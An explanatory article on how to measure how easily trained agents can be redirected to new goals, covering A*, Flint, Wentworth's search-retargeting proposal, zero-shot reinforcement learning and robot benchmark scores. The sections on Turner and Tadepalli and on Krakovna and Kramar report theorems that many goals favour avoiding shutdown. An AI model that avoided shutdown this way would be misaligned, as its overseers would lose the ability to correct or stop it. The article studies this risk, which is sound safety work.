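# Measuring Degrees of Retargetability in Trained Agents

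## What retargetability is and why it comes in degrees

Retargetability is the degree to which a limited change to an agent, or to its instructions, makes it pursue a different goal competently. A car's navigation system is highly retargetable because, given a new address, it plans a route there about as well as it planned the last one. A mechanical clock is barely retargetable at all, and trained neural networks fall somewhere in between. People who work on AI safety care how retargetable a network is because a network whose goal is easy to change is easy to correct but also easy to misuse.

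In this literature, an agent is any system that acts in an environment, such as a robot in a warehouse, a program that plays a video game, or a language model with control of a computer. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching page on reinforcement learning (training by reward). A goal is a specification for scoring the outcomes of behaviour, so an agent can have one without wanting anything. It can be a single target state, such as "the vase stands on the shelf", or a reward function, which gives every outcome a number.

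When the agent is a neural network, its policy is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across inputs. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes anew for each input. An intervention is a change someone makes to redirect the agent, whether to a weight, an activation, an instruction, or the reward signal in further training.

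### A procedure that accepts any destination

The plainest example of a retargetable procedure is much older than today's networks. A* (say "A-star") finds the shortest route between two points on a map, and Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published it in 1968. It keeps a list of partial routes and at every step extends the one with the lowest value of

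$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $n$ is the place the partial route has reached, $g(n)$ is the distance covered so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance that remains. For road maps the straight-line distance is a good estimate. A rule of thumb like this, which steers a search towards promising options, is a heuristic.

When A* plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it adds the road distance to each city and the straight-line distance from there to the destination, then continues from the city with the lowest sum. San Francisco is about 380 miles away by road and about 680 miles from Seattle, so its sum is 1,060. Las Vegas is closer, at 270 miles, but it is 870 miles from Seattle, so its sum is 1,140, and A* continues from San Francisco first. If the destination changes to Denver, the sums become 380 + 950 = 1,330 for San Francisco and 270 + 610 = 880 for Las Vegas, so A* continues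 from Las Vegas first. The code and the road map stay the same. The map is the procedure's world model, meaning the information from which one can predict where an action leads, and it works equally well for every destination.

The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions* uses the word "search" only for this kind of computation inside an agent, not for physical searching, such as a robot lifting cushions to find keys. It also notes that an agent usually receives only a description that lets it recognise a solution, not a method for producing one. This is a large part of why search procedures are easy to redirect, since the goal is a test that the answer has to pass, and it can be replaced with another test.

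### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, approached the subject from physics. An optimizing system, in his definition, tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and goes on doing so when something disturbs it along the way. His first example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two. The program holds an estimate $x$ and keeps nudging it downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Overwrite $x$ with a different number while the program is running and it still ends up at $\sqrt{2}$. (This does not work for every number. With the step size in Flint's code, anything above about 22 sends the estimate off towards infinity, and a small negative number leads to $-\sqrt{2}$. Basins have edges, as Flint himself stresses.)

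Flint proposed three ways to quantify such systems. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system, and how far along each, without changing where it ends up. Duality is the extent to which the part that optimizes is separate from the part being optimized. For example, a robot is clearly separate from the vase it moves, but a growing tree can't be divided this way. Retargetability is whether one can give the system a different set of target configurations "using only a microscopic perturbation" while it remains an optimizing system.

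His examples of retargetability form a scale. The vase-moving robot is at one end, because changing a few memory registers will make it carry the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is at the other end, because no microscopic change will generally send it to another resting place. The tree is in between. It could grow leaves of another shape, but only if somebody edited the genetic code in all of its cells at once. Each edit would be tiny, but there would be an enormous number of them, so whether a change counts as "microscopic" depends on both the size of each edit and the number of edits.

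Retargetability is different from robustness, though both concern what happens after a disturbance. The square-root program is robust to changes in its estimate $x$, because it returns to the same answer if we overwrite $x$. If we instead overwrite the constant 2 with a 3, we retarget the program, and it converges just as reliably on $\sqrt{3}$. A third kind of change breaks the system. Flint described all three using a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If we put a barrier in the way, a good enough robot lifts the ball over it. If we flip the sign on some critical computations, the robot carries the ball to the highest point, and if we flip a bit somewhere else in the code, it stops working altogether.

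A system can be strong on one property and weak on the other. The ball recovers from almost any push, but nobody can redirect it. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a paper on system design, treats flexibility and robustness as related but separate properties and notes that they can conflict when they operate at the same level of a system. For example, if the square-root program restored the constant 2 whenever somebody overwrote it, the program would be more robust, but nobody could retarget it by overwriting that constant.

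In biology, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) similarly places systems along an "axis of persuadability". A clock is at one end, because only physical rewiring changes what it does. Simple self-regulating circuits come next, with a setpoint that can be rewritten, followed by animals, which respond to training, and people, who sometimes respond to an argument. Levin's scale also tracks how much the person making the change has to know, which Flint's examples do not emphasize. Someone rewiring a clock must understand clocks, whereas someone resetting a setpoint must be able to read and write it but need not know how the system will reach the new value.

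A later reviewer, commenting beneath *The ground of optimization*, objected that the definition is just the standard notion of an attractor from dynamical systems theory, and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer a whole class of environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The objection about learning matters in practice for trained agents. A network that reaches a new square in one maze may have changed only a turn or two of its route. Success across many mazes with different walls is much better evidence that its goal has changed.

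### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Flint's robot is easy to retarget because its designers gave the goal a place in memory. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network that way, so it may or may not contain anything similar. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), argued that sufficiently capable networks probably will. He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal "from a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This builds on the conventional description of a search algorithm, found in the course slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), as taking a problem as input and returning a solution, but Wentworth adds the requirement that it handle a broad range of problems.

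Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search doesn't specify how the search works. Many of his readers had pictured it as listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is far too slow for most real problems. Wentworth pointed out that people seldom plan a trip to the grocery store that way. They start from the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, find a free hour, and only then pick a shop near wherever they will be. His definition covers planning but not gathering information or carrying out the plan, and it doesn't require the search to solve every possible problem.

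He expects it in trained systems because he thinks training favours compact policies. The fewer weights a policy needs, the more weights are free to take any value, so compact policies fill more of the space that training explores and training is more likely to find one. If the system also meets a wide variety of problems, a few general parts will do the work of many specialised ones with fewer weights.

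Recursion also favors retargetable search. A good way to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is to start by planning one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is another route-finding problem. A search process can call itself on such subproblems only if it accepts new goals instead of having a single goal built in.

Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialised, but Wentworth argued that they tend to be specialised to the environment and much less to the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with nearly any road trip, whatever its endpoints. There are also general methods for making heuristics. The best understood is to drop some constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, for instance, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length can guide the search in the original maze. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments,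 and Wentworth accepted, that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they cannot have memorised a response, and that where failure is fatal this selects directly for generality.

These arguments are about what training should favour, not observations of trained networks. The compactness step is the weakest. Ivan Vendrov, who said the post had moved him substantially towards its conclusion, replied that the usual training methods favour weights of small magnitude, which may not amount to favouring short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq thought the two preferences might roughly coincide and had some mathematics that hinted at it. Vendrov also noted that recursion needs a network that can feed its results back into itself, which the transformers of 2022 did not do internally. This objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back.

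In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), posted earlier the same month, Wentworth proposed a way to use such a search process if it exists. The proposal assumes good tools for interpretability, which means working out what a network's internal numbers represent. Designers would use them to find the network's own concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. They would then find the search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that this concept becomes its goal. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up with a goal other than the one its training was meant to give it. The designers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Retargeting the search is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly statement of research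 aims, though most of the current work goes into the theory of how concepts form.

The discussion under the proposal showed how much the degree of retargetability matters. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected capable systems to get most of their skill from tuned heuristics, with search playing a minor role. He asked what one would retarget in a system that constantly sets its own subgoals. Wentworth answered, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, that one would change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal, and leave the search free to set subgoals beneath it. Shah thought this was a plausible design for a trained system, though not the one he expected.

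Another commenter there used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish combines a search, which is retargetable, with heuristics that are good only for judging who will win. If it were given the goal of maximising the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but the heuristics would no longer speed it up and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Stockfish can be given the new goal but would pursue it badly, and a yes-or-no definition of retargetability doesn't capture this well. The commenter placed algorithms on a spectrum from "fully specialized" to "fully general" and expected training to favour the specialised side.

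### Three quantities

Flint requires the perturbation to be "microscopic" and the resulting system to be "equally robust". Wentworth requires plans that score well for goals from a "fairly broad" range. Neither said how small, how robust, how broad or how well, and they hardly needed to for their purposes, but measuring retargetability requires it. The three quantities that follow are constructed from their wording, but neither Flint nor Wentworth published them as measures.

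Goal range comes from the phrase "fairly broad". Flint's condition requires only one alternative target, so the sign flip in the ball-carrying robot satisfies it, although the only new goal it yields is the opposite of the old one. A register that holds coordinates for the vase yields as many goals as there are coordinates. But the number of goals alone can mislead, because the square-root program accepts endlessly many, one for each input number, and no one would call it general. Goals should therefore be counted within a test set, $G$, drawn up in advance. The goal range is the set of goals in $G$ to which an intervention can redirect the agent at a stated level of competence. The most informative members of $G$ are held-out goals, which the agent was never trained or rewarded for pursuing. For the other goals, training may have built a separate routine for each, and the intervention may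 only be switching between them.

"Equally robust" and "scores well" both describe retained competence, written $R(g)$ for a goal $g$. $R(g)$ is the redirected agent's gain over the unaltered agent on $g$, divided by the gain of a reference agent, such as one trained on $g$ alone. A value of 1 means the redirected agent matches the reference, and 0 means the intervention didn't improve the agent's score on $g$. Flint's phrase suggests comparing the agent's score on the new goal after the change with its score on the old goal before it. That works poorly when one goal is much harder than the other, because a change in score could then come from the goal rather than the redirection.

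"Microscopic" refers to the intervention's size and its locality, meaning how small a part of the network it touches. Physical size doesn't work as a measure for software, because replacing a robot's entire program is also a microscopic change to its memory chips. Better measures are the number of weights or activations edited, the number of bits needed to describe the edit, or the number of training examples. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a network by changing one activation out of 32,768.

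Goal range and competence mean little unless the size of the edit is limited. Someone allowed to replace every weight could install a different agent trained for any goal on the list, so any network would have full range and full competence. A wide goal range also requires edits of more than one bit, because an edit described by $k$ bits can take at most $2^k$ forms and so can select among at most $2^k$ goals.

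## The range of goals an agent can be redirected to

Measuring the size of an agent's goal range requires deciding how much each goal counts, even when the test set $G$ is fixed. Suppose a warehouse robot can drive to any of 100 floor squares on request but fails at all ten of the fetching jobs its owner has for it. If every goal counts equally, its range covers 100 of 110 goals, or 91 per cent. If the owner weights goals by usefulness, measured by how often they are requested, and four in five requests are for fetching, the range covers 20 per cent.

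A third option is to weight goals by simplicity, so that a goal whose shortest description takes $k$ bits gets the weight $2^{-k}$. Suppose one bit distinguishes driving from fetching, and a driving goal then needs seven more bits to specify the square, while a fetching goal needs four more to specify the item. The driving goals then weigh $100 \times 2^{-8} \approx 0.39$ in total and the fetching goals $10 \times 2^{-5} \approx 0.31$, so the same robot's range covers 56 per cent of the total weight.

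### What counts as a separate goal

With equal weights, anyone can inflate the total by dividing goals more finely. If we cut each floor square into four, the robot has 400 driving goals and its range rises to 98 per cent, though the robot hasn't changed. The simplicity-weighted figure stays at 56 per cent, because each new goal takes two more bits to describe and so gets a quarter of the weight.

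Other goals look different but are equivalent. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish how a goal is written from what it means, which they take to be the ranking it gives to policies. Doubling every number in a utility function and adding three doesn't change the ranking, so infinitely many utility functions express the same goal. Reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress, can also leave a goal unchanged. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. With that extra reward alone, she gets the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. If she also penalises herself by the right amount for slowing down, the extra rewards and penalties cancel, and the best training plan is the same as it was without them.

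Two reward functions that rank policies the same way can reasonably count as one goal. This removes exact duplicates, but reaching one floor square and reaching the one beside it are still separate goals, and how finely to divide such goals is a choice.

Any language for writing goals also leaves some out. The usual reward functions are Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current situation, not on what came before. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and its goal is to turn the same way at both. At the second junction, a left turn must earn more than a right turn if the first turn was left, and less if the first turn was right. A Markov reward can't do this unless the robot's situation at the second junction includes a record of its first turn. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem that every finite environment has goals that no Markov reward can express. Eight of the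 eleven goal languages they list can express more than Markov rewards can.

### Simplicity weights in universal intelligence

Universal intelligence, the best-known measure with simplicity weights, comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to score agents on how well they do across a wide range of tasks. They noted that Garry Kasparov would still play well if somebody changed the rules of chess, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

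In their framework an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment therefore includes the goal. A maze with cheese in the left corner is one environment, and the same maze with cheese in the right corner is another. An agent $\pi$ scores

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. The set $E$ holds every computable environment whose rewards stay within that limit. There are infinitely many of these, which rules out equal weights, since any positive weight would add up to infinity.

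Many unequal weightings would avoid this problem, and Legg and Hutter chose to weight environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits just as well and gives 58. They argued that a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for preferring the simpler hypothesis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging agents over many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

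Occam's razor is an even weaker argument for simplicity weights when measuring retargetability, because it concerns which hypotheses are likely to be true, and a goal isn't a hypothesis. People also often want things that take a long time to specify. The better argument for these weights is that they limit how much splitting one goal into several narrower ones can raise the score.

Universal intelligence also varies the world and the goal together, so an agent can do well by coping with unfamiliar mazes even if it always looks for cheese. A measure of goal range would keep the maze fixed and change the goal. In addition, no program can compute $K$ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a test from it.

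### Turner and Tadepalli's n-retargetability

One can avoid weighting unrelated goals against each other by comparing each goal only with rearrangements of itself. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, built a formal definition of retargetability this way. Their first example is a simplified Pac-Man who can end up in one of three ways. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either an apple or a cherry. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and Pac-Man picks the outcome with the highest one. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways:

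| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Pac-Man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

These six rows form an orbit, the set of all rearrangements (permutations) of one parameter setting. Let the set $A$ contain only the ghost outcome and the set $B$ contain the two fruit outcomes. Pac-Man prefers $A$ in two rows and $B$ in four.

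In general, let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision-maker with parameter setting $\theta$ brings about an outcome in $B$. The decision-maker is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

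Pac-Man passes, because swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple does this for both of the ghost rows.

A decision-maker is $n$-retargetable if there are $n$ permutations that each redirect it in this way. Every setting they produce must be allowed, and different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting points. Pac-Man is 2-retargetable, since one can swap the ghost with either the apple or the cherry. The two swaps turn the first row into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and the second into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). All four settings are different.

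Turner and Tadepalli proved that if a decision-maker is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$. The proof counts $n$ settings that favour $B$ for each setting that favours $A$, without counting any of them twice. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restate the result as a share, with at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings favouring $B$ if ties are ignored. For Pac-Man, where $n = 2$, this is at least two thirds.

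The theorem was meant to show why agents with many different goals might all try to stay alive or keep their options open. For that purpose, $A$ is a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and $B$ is a large set that the agent can reach only if it avoids $A$. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can reach far more screens after leaving the first room than before, so an ideal player that maximises a reward for the final screen is $n$-retargetable out of the room for a very large $n$.

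Real learning algorithms may be much less retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the item rewards Turner and Tadepalli consider, so changing those rewards can't retarget it to anything outside. An algorithm that can explore a few rooms further will fetch a sword instead of a key if somebody swaps the two items' rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. This is plausible, but they support it with examples and informal arguments, not measurements.

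Turner and Tadepalli say explicitly that retargetability in these examples is a property of the training process. The parameter $\theta$ is the reward function used in training, so changing it means training another agent. A process can therefore be highly retargetable even if nobody can redirect any of the agents it produces.

The number $n$ is also not a count of goals. A decision-maker that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random gets a fruit two times in three under every setting. No setting favours the ghost, so a permutation has nothing to change and the random chooser passes trivially. A decision-maker that always goes for the apple passes for the same reason. The table below adds a constructed count of the outcomes each decision-maker can be made to reach reliably by some choice of $\theta$.

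| Decision-maker | Retargetable from ghost to fruit? | Outcomes reached reliably under some setting |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Picks at random | Yes, trivially | 0 of 3 |
| Always picks the apple | Yes, trivially | 1 of 3 |
| Always picks the ghost | No | 1 of 3 |

The count in the last column is much closer to a goal range.

### Successor features and forward-backward representations

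The definition allows $\theta$ to be either set before training or given as an input to a trained agent. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, it is an input. The agent first trains on records of how actions change the world, without being told what it will have to do. It then receives a new reward function and must act well on it immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) rules out further training and planning once the reward function is given, because either would produce behaviour that the trained network doesn't already contain. These agents can therefore have a wide goal range without running a search algorithm such as A* when they receive a goal.

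They can do this because a policy's score depends linearly on the rewards. Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ be the time the agent will spend in state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Later visits count for less, with a visit $t$ steps ahead counting as $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The policy's expected score for a reward function $r$ is then

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

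Anyone who knows $M^{\pi}$ can work out how well $\pi$ would do on any reward at all, just by multiplying and adding.

Successor features, the older of the two main methods, shrink this table. A designer picks a few features $\phi(s)$, such as a robot's speed and the height of its torso, and the network learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the accumulated totals gives the policy's score. The agent keeps a library of policies and in each state takes the action with the highest score under any of them. The drawback is that someone has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that a robot that should be able to reach any location would need one feature per location.

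Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward method (FB) learns the features as well. It has two networks, $F$ and $B$, which both output lists of $d$ numbers. $B(s')$ describes how an agent can get to state $s'$. $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if it then follows policy $\pi_z$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that selects the policy. Training draws many values of $z$ at random and adjusts both networks until the product $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')$ matches $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$, divided by how common $s'$ is in the data. Each match needs only recorded steps and no rewards. (In the original version $B$ also takes an action as input, which the formulas here leave out.)

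When a new reward arrives, the agent turns it into a $z$ by averaging over states in the training data:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, r(s)\,B(s) \,\right]$$

It then takes, in every state, the action with the highest product of $F$ and $z$:

$$\pi_{z}(s) = \arg\max_a \; F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

This works because substituting the formula for $z_r$ into $F^{\top}z_r$ gives the sum of $M^{\pi_z}$ times $r$, which is the score of $\pi_z$ on the new reward. The agent therefore always takes the action with the highest score under its own policy, and a policy that does this in every state is optimal.

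For example, a robot stands on the middle square of a three-square corridor, where the right-hand square has a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is one half. $B$ is (1, 0, 0) for the left square, (0, 1, 0) for the middle and (0, 0, 1) for the right. Up to a constant factor, $z$ is (0, 0, 1). If the robot steps right and stays there, it spends one unit of discounted time on the middle square and one on the right, so $F$ is (0, 1, 1). If it first waits a step, $F$ is (0, 1.5, 0.5), and if it first steps left, $F$ is (0.5, 1.25, 0.25). The dot products with $z$ are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the robot steps right. Moving the reward to the left square would change $z$ to (1, 0, 0) and send the robot left without changing any weights.

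### Where the guarantee stops

Now suppose $B$ outputs only two numbers, (1, 0) for both ends of the corridor and (0, 1) for the middle. A reward on the left then gives the same $z$ as a reward on the right, so the robot can't tell them apart. A reward of 1 on the left and −1 on the right gives a $z$ of zero, as if there were no reward. $z$ fully preserves only rewards with equal values at both ends. These rewards are the weighted sums of the two features, a set called the features' linear span. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) state in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that the policy is guaranteed to be optimal for rewards in the linear span of the learned features.

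Touati and Ollivier prove a stronger result, which gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward, but they assume that the product of $F$ and $B$ matches $M$ exactly. An exact match takes about as many features as there are state-action pairs, and with that many features the span includes every reward. Practical systems use far fewer. About 100 was enough for navigation in Touati and Ollivier's experiments, and Bendib and colleagues use 50 by default.

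A weaker guarantee holds when the match is imperfect. If the average error in the product is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent's score is within $3\varepsilon \lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible, where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward in absolute size. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a common setting, the product averages 100, so an error of 1 is only one per cent. The formula then allows a loss of 300 times the largest reward, but the best and worst possible scores are only 200 times the largest reward apart. The bound is therefore uninformative for a network with one per cent error, and its performance has to be measured by experiment.

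Di Ventura and colleagues compared the sources of error in successor features and FB, using a grid world of 104 squares, small enough to compute everything exactly. With successor features, some of the error came from approximating the reward as a linear function of the features, and this part vanished as they added more features. By their accounting, FB had no such error, because it doesn't assume in advance that rewards are linear in anything, but it did have error from the imperfect match between $F^{\top}B$ and $M$. The total error was about the same for both methods.

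Even a perfect FB agent cannot achieve some goals. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) gives the example of a world with one state and two actions, where the goal is to take both actions equally often. No reward on single actions expresses this goal. FB's policies may also always take the same action in a given state, and then none of them can achieve it. The paper's variant of FB adds a bonus for varied behaviour during training, so that the agent also learns random policies, and then searches over values of $z$ for one that suits the goal. This widens the range of goals considerably, but each such goal requires a new search.

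*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) instead simplifies FB. Its one-step version predicts only where the policy that collected the data would go, then picks the action that looks best assuming that policy takes over afterwards. Like FB, it accepts any reward. Di Ventura and colleagues describe its results as good but note that it no longer guarantees optimality, because it improves on the original policy by only a single step.

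### Scores on robot benchmarks

The standard test for these agents is ExORL, a collection of recorded movements by simulated robots. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* to compare FB with their extension, BREEZE, which keeps the agent close to actions in the data and uses more expressive networks. Each figure below is an average over four tasks. For Walker, a two-legged robot, and Quadruped, a four-legged one, the tasks include standing, walking and running. For Jaco, a robot arm, each task is to reach one of four places. The data come from RND, an exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states.

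| Robot | FB, full data | BREEZE, full data | FB, 100,000 steps | BREEZE, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 661 | 693 | 264 | 525 |
| Jaco | 32 | 84 | 7 | 36 |
| Quadruped | 671 | 725 | 176 | 474 |

Both methods can take any reward function as input, and with the full data both do reasonably well on the two walking robots. But the scores depend heavily on the data the agent is trained on. When Zheng and colleagues trained FB on data from a different exploration method, PROTO, its Quadruped score fell from 671 to 222 on the same four tasks. They also checked whether the networks satisfied the theory, and found that many of FB's predictions for the time spent in a state were negative, which is impossible, and others were far too large.

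Most methods train on random goals $z$ drawn evenly from all directions. Bendib and colleagues object that a robot's behaviour can vary in only a limited number of ways. With 1,000 features, a random direction has on average only a thousandth of its squared length along any given direction, so most random goals have little to do with anything the robot's behaviour can affect. Every policy then scores about the same, which leaves little to learn from. They proved that the average variance between policies' scores equals the total variance in behaviour divided by the number of features, and that under their assumptions it shrinks to zero as features are added. In their experiments, the usual methods did steadily worse beyond about 100 features and failed almost completely on two of the three robots at 750 and 1,000.

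Their remedy is to take training goals from the data. They cut out stretches of recorded movement, find the $z$ on which each stretch would score best, and draw new goals from a distribution fitted to those $z$ values. In one comparison, this raised the average score from 464 to 579 on Cheetah, from 560 to 611 on Walker and from 634 to 704 on Quadruped. The Quadruped gain is well within the spread between training runs, which was ±124 points for the usual method. The average improvement across all their benchmarks and methods was 20 per cent. Changing the weights on training goals can evidently change what an agent can do, as well as how its range is scored.

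All these figures rest on four tasks per robot, which is a small sample of "any reward", and the tasks are less varied than they sound. For Cheetah they are walking and running, forwards and backwards. The walking reward rises with speed up to 2 metres per second and the running reward up to 10, so a robot that runs forwards at full speed also earns the maximum reward for walking forwards. Running forwards and running backwards are therefore enough for all four tasks. Without a reference agent, the raw scores also can't be used to compare robots.

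### Trained and held-out goals

A goal range should always be reported with separate figures for trained and held-out goals, because an agent could succeed on trained goals by using a separate routine for each. Sorting goals into the two groups takes some care, because training on one goal often amounts to training on others.

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent that learns to reach the coin also learns to reach the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was already optimal the training-compatible goal set, and here it includes both goals. Although the agent was never rewarded for reaching the end as such, it would be misleading to count that goal as held out, because an agent that complies with a request to reach the end may only be doing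 what it did in training. The two goals require different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else, and researchers who tested this found that the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar use this set to extend the power-seeking theorem to trained agents. Rearranging the rewards for states the agent never visited in training does not affect its training record. Under their assumptions, the shutdown state's reward can be swapped with that of each state the agent could reach and keep returning to in a new situation. With nine such states, at least nine tenths of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. To turn this fraction into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. As with the warehouse robot, different weights would give a different figure.

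In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the boundary between training goals and held-out goals is less clear. A Walker agent isn't trained specifically to walk before it is tested on walking, so the task is nominally held out. But the agent has trained on many random values of $z$, some of which may be close to the $z$ for walking. Di Ventura and colleagues expect performance to fall on rewards far from those in training, so it would help to report each test goal's distance from the training rewards.

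Bendib and colleagues take their training goals from movements the robot has made, and they note that benchmark tasks also tend to be things the robot can plausibly do. Some of their method's 20 per cent improvement may therefore have come from practising on goals closer to those in the test.

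## How much competence survives the redirection

Retained competence makes raw scores like Walker's and Quadruped's comparable by setting each against that of a reference agent:

$$R(g) = \frac{V_e(g) - V_0(g)}{V_{\text{ref}}(g) - V_0(g)}$$

Here $V_e(g)$ is the redirected agent's score on goal $g$, $V_0(g)$ is the unaltered agent's score on the same goal, and $V_{\text{ref}}(g)$ is the reference agent's.

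Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels to the loading bay, and someone edits it to go to the packing table instead. The edited robot reaches the table on 72 trips out of 100. The unedited robot reaches it on 30, because the table is on one of its usual routes, and a robot trained only to reach the table does so on 90. Then $R(g) = (72-30)/(90-30) = 0.7$.

If we didn't subtract $V_0$, the edited robot would score 72/90 = 0.8, but an edit that did nothing would score 30/90 = 0.33. Subtracting $V_0$ removes the credit for passing the table by accident. $R$ is negative when the edit does worse than no edit, so an edit that stopped the robot from moving would score −0.5. A stricter goal that counts only trips ending at the table also reduces the accidental credit, because the unedited robot always drives on to the bay and so scores close to zero.

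$R$ becomes unreliable when $V_0$ is close to $V_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the new target is a junction just before the loading bay, which the unedited robot already reaches on 88 of 100 trips and a specialist on 90. The denominator is 2, so one extra successful trip raises $R$ by 0.5. At this success rate, chance alone typically moves the count by about three trips, so a useless edit could easily score 1.5 or −1.5. It is better to leave out goals where the gap between $V_0$ and $V_{\text{ref}}$ is below a minimum chosen before anyone sees the edited robot's results, and to report how many goals this removed.

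### The choice of reference agent

The same 72 trips can look good or mediocre, depending on the reference:

| Reference agent | Successful trips | $R(g)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the packing table | 100 | 0.60 |
| Robot trained only for the packing table | 90 | 0.70 |
| The same robot before the edit, going to the loading bay | 82 | 0.81 |

An optimal policy is the most stable reference because it doesn't depend on how any agent was trained, but it can usually be computed only in small environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used A* to compute one for text-based mazes and compared it with the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell steadily as the mazes got larger and had more walls. An agent like this would have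 a lower $R$ on distant goals even if the redirection were perfect, because it didn't navigate optimally before the redirection either.

A specialist with the same network and training budget corrects for this, but requires one training run per goal. If the specialist's training stopped too early, the redirected agent may beat it and score above 1.

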